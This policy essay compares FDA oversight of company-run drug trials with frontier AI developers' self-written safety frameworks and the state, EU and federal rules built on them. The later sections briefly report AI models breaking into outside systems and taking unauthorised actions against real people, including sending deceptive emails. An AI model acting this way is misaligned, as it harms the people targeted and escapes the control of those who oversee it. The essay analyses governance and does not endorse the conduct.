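The fee a company pays for FDA review is a milder conflict of interest than it sounds, because the company owes it whether or not the drug is approved and can't take its business to a more lenient agency. The review deadlines, which industry helps negotiate every five years, are a greater risk. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size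 of this effect is uncertain.

### Do company-funded trials favour the company?

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of company-funded studies would.

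The usual checks of trial quality did not explain the difference. Company-funded studies did about as well as others at randomly assigning patients to treatments and following up with them, and better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their results less often.

The review concludes that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, but its comparison does not fully establish this. Companies may put their money into better drugs. They may also test their drugs against weaker competing drugs, which would be a bias in the choice of comparison, not in the data.

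*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which sold the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

Oostrom applied this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's average advantage over the weakest treatment in its trial was 0.35 standard deviations, and funding from its own manufacturer added 0.17, or 49% of that average. Such funding also raised the drug's chance of coming first in the trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%. The effect was largest in comparisons between trials funded by different companies.

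Company-funded and other trials of the same pair had similar lengths, doses and patients, and the small differences in these explained only about 4% of the bias. That estimate is imprecise, with a range of up to 45%, and it leaves out features Oostrom couldn't observe, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

Publication bias explains much more of the effect. Trials were more likely to reach a journal when the sponsor's drug did well, while the link between results and publication was weak for drugs without a sponsor's involvement. Adding 77 unpublished trials to the data reduced the effect of sponsorship by 20%. Oostrom estimates how many more trials remain hidden and concludes that publication bias could account for between 50% and 90% of the effect. The higher figure depends on the assumption that sponsors ran four trials for every one in the data, so it is closer to an informed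 guess than a measurement.

The most important limitation in applying this evidence to the FDA is that 86% of the treatment groups come from trials published after the drug's approval. Many of these trials served to win customers. In one, Merck compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug. Oostrom reports that Merck's own chief scientist counted the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". The 49% figure is therefore a better description of the evidence doctors read than of the evidence the FDA relies on.

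### What the FDA saw and what journals printed

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with what journals had published about those trials. The FDA had judged about half the trials successful, but 94% of those in the journals appeared to be.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. They measured effect size as the drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations.

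| | 12 older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | 4 newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in FDA reviews | 74 | 30 |
| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported as unsuccessful | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size in FDA reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The drugs still beat a placebo in the FDA's figures, but by less than the journals suggested. For the older drugs, the reduction ranged from 10% for fluoxetine to 41% for nefazodone, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. The improvement in reporting for newer drugs looks real, but it is based on few products. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap between the journal and FDA figures for the newer drugs disappeared.

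Most of the missing trials were never published, and others were published in a misleading form. Two unsuccessful trials of desvenlafaxine were published only as a single combined article, which departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined the same two trials using the original method, they found no significant benefit.

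The FDA receives protocols before trials begin, so a company cannot easily hide a failed trial or claim that it had meant to measure something else. SB 53 does not require AI developers to register safety tests before running them, so outsiders cannot tell how many tests a developer ran before choosing which to describe.

The FDA sees every trial, but it doesn't have to give failures much weight. Its reviews of the antidepressant vilazodone list five failed trials and two successful ones, and it approved the drug in 2011. A useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of succeeding in two trials out of two, but about a 1 in 80 chance of succeeding in at least two out of seven. Some of the vilazodone trials may have failed for reasons other than the drug not working, such as an ineffective dose. Even so, a standard of two successes is much weaker if the sponsor can keep running trials.

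Public registries give everyone else part of the FDA's advantage. Since 2005, leading medical journals have published only trials that were registered in advance, and a 2007 law required sponsors to register most trials and post their results. Oostrom found that sponsorship had a smaller effect after 2005 and among registered trials, although norms were changing at the same time. The government has enforced the law weakly. Turner and colleagues cite a tracker's estimate that it has forgone more than $5 billion in fines.

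### Which biases does FDA review catch?

| Source of bias | How well FDA review catches it |
|---|---|
| Companies leave failed trials unpublished | Well: the agency usually has the protocols and asks for the results |
| Companies switch outcomes or methods of analysis | Well: reviewers compare the analysis with the plan and rerun it |
| The design favours the drug | Partly: staff can object, but the sponsor writes the protocol |
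| Hospitals record false data | Partly: inspectors visit few sites |
| Harm is rare or takes years to appear | Poorly before approval: trials are too small and too short |

Turner's comparison can't help with the last three rows because it treats the FDA's reviews as the correct answer, so any bias the agency missed would appear in both sets of figures. In *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani examined results in the public registry and found no cluster just past the threshold for success, where manipulated results would tend to collect. That counts against widespread tampering with the final analysis, though it would not reveal a badly chosen comparison.

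Critics of the trials' design include two former FDA leaders, Prasad and Makary, who acknowledge that the agency has let companies test new drugs against treatments that American patients no longer receive. Such a trial can make a drug look more useful than it is, even if the company runs and reports it honestly.

Inspection is the most limited part of the system. In 2007 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The agency tends to choose the sites that matter most to a trial's result, so it checks more than 1% of the important data, but most hospitals running trials can expect no visit.

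When inspectors did find misconduct, doctors rarely heard about it. Charles Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious problems at one or more sites, including false information in 22 of the trials. Only three of the 78 articles that reported on these trials mentioned what the inspectors had found. The FDA could exclude a suspect site from its own analysis, but a doctor reading the journal would not have known that the site was suspect.

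### Vioxx: harm after approval

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 as a painkiller that would cause less stomach damage than older drugs. Merck compared it with one of those drugs, naproxen, in a trial of about 8,000 patients. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, against four taking naproxen. The journal article on the trial, published in November 2000, left out three of the 20 heart attacks.

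The FDA had all 20 cases nearly four years before Merck withdrew the drug, so missing trial data cannot explain why the agency was slow to act. The journal's readers, however, got an incomplete count, and ProMarket, an economics publication, says that Merck hid the danger.

Part of the explanation is that the trial had no placebo group, so its data could not rule out Merck's argument that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The FDA also lacked the power to order a new warning or another safety trial, and it spent more than a year negotiating a label change, which came in April 2002. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps showed about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug, and Merck withdrew it. About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by then.

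Psaty and Kronmal (2008) later found a subtler problem in documents released through lawsuits. In April 2001 Merck had analysed two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory loss and counted 34 deaths on Vioxx against 12 on placebo. That July it reported 29 deaths against 17 to the FDA, in an analysis that left out many deaths that occurred after patients stopped treatment. Both are recognised ways to count, but the second made the risk look much smaller. A regulator can therefore have a company's data and still miss a danger if it relies on the company's choice of analysis instead of running its own in time.

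The 2007 law that required companies to post trial results also let the FDA order safety studies and label changes after approval. That was the right fix for part of the problem, because no affordable trial will find every rare harm beforehand. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 20,000 cases among 20 million users.

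### Aducanumab: a regulator against its advisers

The FDA's handling of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, is the best-known recent reason not to assume that a public regulator's judgement is independent. Biogen ran two pivotal trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. With later data included, patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial still showed no benefit.

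FDA staff worked closely with Biogen on the reanalysis and wrote a joint briefing document with the company for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA's statistician disagreed with the document's favourable assessment. In November 2020 the advisers voted on whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, none said yes and one was uncertain.

The agency approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it improves a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. In this case the measurement was the amount of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. Three advisers resigned. A congressional investigation in 2022 called the process "rife with irregularities".

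This looks like capture, although pressure from patients with a fatal disease and few treatments probably mattered too. Keeping the decision inside government did not prevent it. But enough of the evidence was public for others to act on it. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, declined to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, few patients took it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Anyone could read the FDA statistician's objections before the vote, whereas the authorized representative's concerns about MCAS at Boeing stayed within the company.

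### The cost of waiting, and who should pay for proof

A regulator can also harm patients by keeping a good drug from them. These patients rarely know they were harmed, whereas the victims of a dangerous drug can testify before Congress, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments, and that the loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. Critics reply that the decline began before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. Some of the lost drugs would also have been useless. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that had entered the market before the amendments, it judged roughly 1,000 of them ineffective.

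A later paper, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008), gives the argument firmer support. It estimated that the faster reviews paid for by user fees saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the scheme and later withdrawn by companies took at most 56,000. This is good evidence that slow review harms patients, but not that trials are unnecessary, because the reform changed how fast the FDA reviewed the evidence, not the standard of proof.

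The right standard may also depend on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against that of rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they would accept a false-positive rate of about 25% instead of 2.5%. For prostate cancer they would accept less than 2.5%.

Who should pay for the trials is a separate question. Making the sponsor pay is fair in the sense that the sponsor will earn the profits, and it spares taxpayers the cost of testing thousands of failures. It also discourages companies from testing drugs they privately expect to fail. Suppose a pivotal trial costs $35 million, the average that Oostrom cites for late-stage trials. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, so a company that knows its drug is useless should run the trial only if approval would bring in more than $1.4 billion.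 If the company needs two successes and can stop after a failure, the figure rises to about $57 billion, more than almost any drug is worth. As long as a sponsor cannot sell a drug without proof, the cost of trials makes it act on what it knows about the drug, without the FDA having to learn it first.

A public body could instead run the trials at the sponsor's expense. That would remove much of the sponsor's control over design and publication, but officials would need to manage hundreds of complex studies. The comparisons above suggest that trial registration and full access to data correct much of the bias for much less money.

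### One trial by default

In February 2026 Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Prasad, then head of the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one pivotal trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default for new drugs. Draft guidance followed in June. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the confirmatory evidence could come from trials in a related disease, from similar drugs or from knowledge of how the drug works. The law firm thinks the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas sponsors previously had to justify omitting one.

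The change is smaller than the announcement implied. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study, and that industry was funding a growing share of the studies. The law firm Latham & Watkins says in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* that the new text largely describes what the agency already does.

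Prasad and Makary argue that a second trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can delay a drug by years, and that two badly designed trials prove no more than one. They would rather reviewers spend their time getting a single trial right. They are correct that repeating a trial repeats its flaws. But the value of a second trial depends on how many ineffective drugs get tested. A simple calculation shows this, assuming 10,000 candidates and trials that detect a working drug 90% of the time.

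| Share of candidates that work | Useless share of drugs that pass one trial | Useless share of drugs that pass two | Working drugs lost by requiring the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 450 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% | 90 |

One trial is probably enough in fields where most candidate drugs work, because a second would mainly reject good ones. Relying on one trial is risky in a field like Alzheimer's disease, where nearly every candidate has failed. The draft guidance warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient when a drug was unlikely to work in the first place.

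Confirmatory evidence is supposed to make up for the lack of a second trial, but it can be persuasive and wrong. Aducanumab had a plausible mechanism and clearly reduced amyloid. If Biogen had run only its successful trial, the FDA would have had a positive result, a biological explanation and no failed trial of the same design to raise doubts. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills objects to the new default and wants consistent standards for all products. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a different concern from former FDA officials, about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

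### A thinner agency and an unfinished experiment in disclosure

A public agency that judges company-run trials needs enough staff to do so. In 2025 the government announced cuts of about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but other staff left or retired early. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 and that companies were finding it harder to deal with.

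The FDA's leadership has been unstable too. Makary resigned in May 2026. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). RAPS's *Sara Brenner to return as acting FDA Commissioner* reports that Brenner, an adviser to the health secretary, now takes over as acting commissioner, after Heidi Overton's nomination for the permanent post was withdrawn. Whatever the scientific merits of one trial per drug, an agency in this state may find it attractive partly because staff have less to read.

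The FDA has become more open about its refusals to approve drugs. It used to keep these refusals, called complete response letters, secret while an application was pending, so the public had to rely on the company's explanation and could not check it. The FDA says its researchers found in 2015 that companies' announcements left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, companies failed to mention this about 40% of the time.

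In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 of its drug rejection letters, and in September it released 89 more and promised to post new ones promptly. It stopped publishing them in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and resumed in July with 14 letters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026). The agency has also proposed a rule that would give the practice a firmer legal basis. BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* quotes an observer whose impression is that companies now disclose more, though she had seen no formal count.

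FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) describes a proposed pilot that would delegate a little more. Universities or contract research organisations would help sponsors prepare their applications for first human trials. According to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*, these institutions would both help write the protocols and review them. Contract research organisations depend on drug companies for their income, so the FDA would need to know whether they had ever told a client that its trial was unsafe.

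## The documentary record: AI developers' own catastrophic-risk rules

Unlike drug companies, frontier developers write the standard their products must meet and decide for themselves whether a model passes. Researchers could check banks' estimates against defaults, but there is no record of past catastrophes against which to check developers' decisions. Most of the evidence therefore comes from documents: successive versions of the safety frameworks, and the laws and agreements that governments have built on them.

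### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

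Governments then encouraged other companies to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company chose its own level, and no government could penalise a company for choosing badly.

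Legislators later made frameworks compulsory. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it must then show by other means that it complies.

| Task | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, from January 2027) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
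|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | State defines catastrophe and lists topics; developer writes the rest | Same as California | Code names four risks to cover; developer decides how much risk is acceptable |
| Producing the evidence | Developer | Developer | Developer, usually with outside evaluators |
| Judging compliance | Developer | Developer | Developer, which reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office |
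| Checking that judgement | State receives risk summaries and incident reports | New state office oversees developers | AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Imposing consequences | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue; orders to withdraw a model |

California and New York have mainly taken back the power to impose consequences, along with a little of the checking. The EU has taken back much more of both. It has also settled which risks a framework must cover, a question on which developers disagree. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies presumably had similar technical knowledge, so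 they disagreed largely about priorities. The Code includes harmful manipulation among its four risks, so every company that signs must cover it.

State fines depend on what a developer has chosen to write in its framework. A vague framework is hard to breach, and SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers can also separate their legal obligations from their more ambitious promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary that the EU Code requires. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise has separate compliance documents for SB 53. California's attorney general can probably enforce only the document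 that a company designates as its legal framework, so a breach of the better-known policy might not break the law.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. A model crosses the higher weapons threshold, for example, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

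OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
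| Setting thresholds and amending the text | Board approves changes proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Testing | Own staff, with some outside evaluators | Own staff, with some outside evaluators |
| Deciding on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

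The chief executive has a central role in each company. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations but management decides. Anthropic has somewhat stronger internal checks. Its board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, before changing the policy. The board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

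Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Anthropic decides whether these conditions are met, although the Trust can request a review at any time. Anthropic selects the reviewers with the Trust's approval, and they may not have a financial interest in the company.

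Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Such a check can prove little about safety. Investigators found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process in certifying the 737 MAX.

Developers sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions about their own products. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It published this conclusion the day after reaching it. This is better evidence of good faith than a favourable result would have been. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and would also decide which safeguards were sufficient.

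### How the rules have changed

Both companies have revised their frameworks repeatedly. The table gives the main changes and the reasons the companies offered.

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removed mass manipulation from its tracked risks | Usage rules and investigations of misuse would deal with it | Looser |
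| April 2025 | OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards | The overall risk would already have changed | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users was the larger threat | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to meet fixed safety levels whatever its rivals did | A careful company that paused alone could leave careless ones in the lead | Looser |
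| February 2026 | Anthropic introduced regular risk reports and public safety goals | More transparency and accountability | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the change log | Tighter |

Most of the looser versions of these rules give the company more freedom to act, while most of the tighter ones require it to explain itself or consult someone. Exceptions include the threshold Anthropic added in March 2025 for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

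The change on insiders took effect eight days before Anthropic released its first model under that security standard. This resembles the pattern Colliard looked for in banks, where firms choose a more convenient measure when a strict one becomes expensive. But an honest company would also be most likely to find flaws in a rule when first applying it, so the timing does not settle Anthropic's motive.

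Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy was the most important change. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now says it cannot follow its own recommendations for the industry unilaterally. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive and argues that the earlier text was clear about when the company would pause.

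Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every serious competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. The promise does not cover a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic cites as its reason for the change. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it does not promise to.

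Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable. If three companies are close together and one stops, the other two may reach the same capability a few months later with weaker safeguards. But this risk is a reason for a public rule that binds all three, and Anthropic itself says third parties should ideally judge every frontier developer's safety case. In the theory of delegation, a limit works because the regulator sets it and the firm cannot change it. A company's own limit offers less protection if the company can change it when it becomes a competitive disadvantage.

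### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how a developer can revise a rule just as it begins to matter. The company worries that AI that speeds up its own development could bring every other threat sooner. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

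Doubling the pace is a more demanding test than it may sound. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make models nine times larger in effective terms each year, two years of progress in one would make them 81 times larger.

Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version covers a case where AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress decline. If progress without the tools would have fallen to a threefold gain each year, and the tools restored it to ninefold, they would have doubled the pace. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall trend would be steady and might well remain so.

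This is a defensible reading of what the threshold should detect, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change near the beginning. But the change makes the threshold harder to reach, and the company adopted it a week before assessing its models for that report.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the August report with access to private data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low. However, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

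Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, in which the company based its claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

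The episode is mildly encouraging because Anthropic reached a less convenient conclusion soon after an outside reviewer publicly disagreed with it. But the review may not have been the cause. The company was preparing to sell shares, and securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so a different public authority had already given it a reason to be candid.

### Checking promises against conduct

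Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. These scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and they measure what a company has written, which may be more or less careful than what it does.

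Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used companies' disclosures to score 16 of them on promises made in 2023. The average score was just over 50%, but it was only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a low score may partly reflect a lack of disclosure.

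Developers also report some of their own failures. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy's update page that in 2024 it found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Its remedies included a longer testing interval, more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. A company that writes its own standard can respond to a breach by changing the standard, which Boeing and the banks could not do alone.

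A more serious lapse came to light in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. It then took a less favourable view of the earlier risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who read only the policy during those months would have believed the protection was fully in place, and the company apparently believed so too.

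Outside reviewers can find some of these problems, but the public may not learn what evidence they saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. This is much better than publishing nothing, but readers must largely take METR's judgement on trust.

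A developer does not have to act on a critical review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. An FDA reviewer with the same objection to a drug application could recommend that the agency refuse approval.

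Warnings raised inside a company are even harder to see. In September, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Outsiders could not have learned this from any of OpenAI's published frameworks.

### What staff can tell an outside evaluator

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which tests are weak and which results deserve attention. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can do that.

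Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

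Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Confidential material shared with an evaluator does need protection, and a well-meaning employee could share too much. But OpenAI wrote the confidentiality rules, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty. Whatever the researchers did, their colleagues now have a reason to be cautious with evaluators. Boeing's authorized representatives reported undue pressure even though federal rules prohibited interference with their work.

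SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who speaks to one has to rely on the employer's permission or on other laws.

### Federal authority without a public rulebook

The federal government has tested frontier models for some time, with the developers' consent. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it evaluate models before and after release. The government can therefore check some of the developers' evidence, but the agreements do not let it block a release.

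The executive order of 2 June 2026 was a step towards a regular system of voluntary review. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the order gave officials 60 days to produce a testing framework that would define which models qualified.

That month, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 using export controls, a power designed to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company made them available again. Without a published standard, other developers could not tell how to avoid similar restrictions.

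The testing framework has not filled that gap for the public, because the administration presented a draft to developers in August but did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, using tests that may be classified.

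Some secrecy is sensible because a published test for cyberattack skills could help both attackers and developers who want to cheat on it. But this risk does not justify hiding which companies the framework covers or what happens when a model fails. The FAA publishes its certification standards while keeping manufacturers' designs confidential.

One reported provision would go further than any state law by limiting the access of the developer's own employees to the model during the review. If the final framework includes this, the government would gain some control over internal use. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even though several Chinese open-weight models are nearly as capable as the best American models.

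The September accord relies more on the companies. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only a start. In December the companies agreed to set up their internal teams by the end of the month. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026).

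The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for minimum internal standards, so a company may choose its auditor before it decides what the auditor will check. This makes it easier to adjust the standards to suit the audit, although an auditor hired early could also help improve them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but her description of the gap is accurate. The accord also gives auditors no right to interview staff, which matters more after the dismissals at OpenAI.

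### Why did developers write the rules?

The usual explanation for why developers wrote their own rules is that only they had the necessary knowledge and access to the models. This was largely true in 2023. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute that November, and the United States was only beginning to set up its own. Rules were needed, and legislators would have struggled to write detailed ones.

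Lack of access is a weaker explanation now. Besides the American testing agreements, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment that became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Nolan reports that the institute found the models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. Outsiders can learn important things once they have access, and a legislature could require developers to provide it.

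Lack of knowledge still hampers regulators, but it hampers developers too. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it has found its automated-research threshold hard to define. A government that wrote detailed thresholds in 2023 would probably have needed to rewrite them too. This is a good reason not to fix technical details in a statute, but it doesn't justify letting developers also judge whether they have complied.

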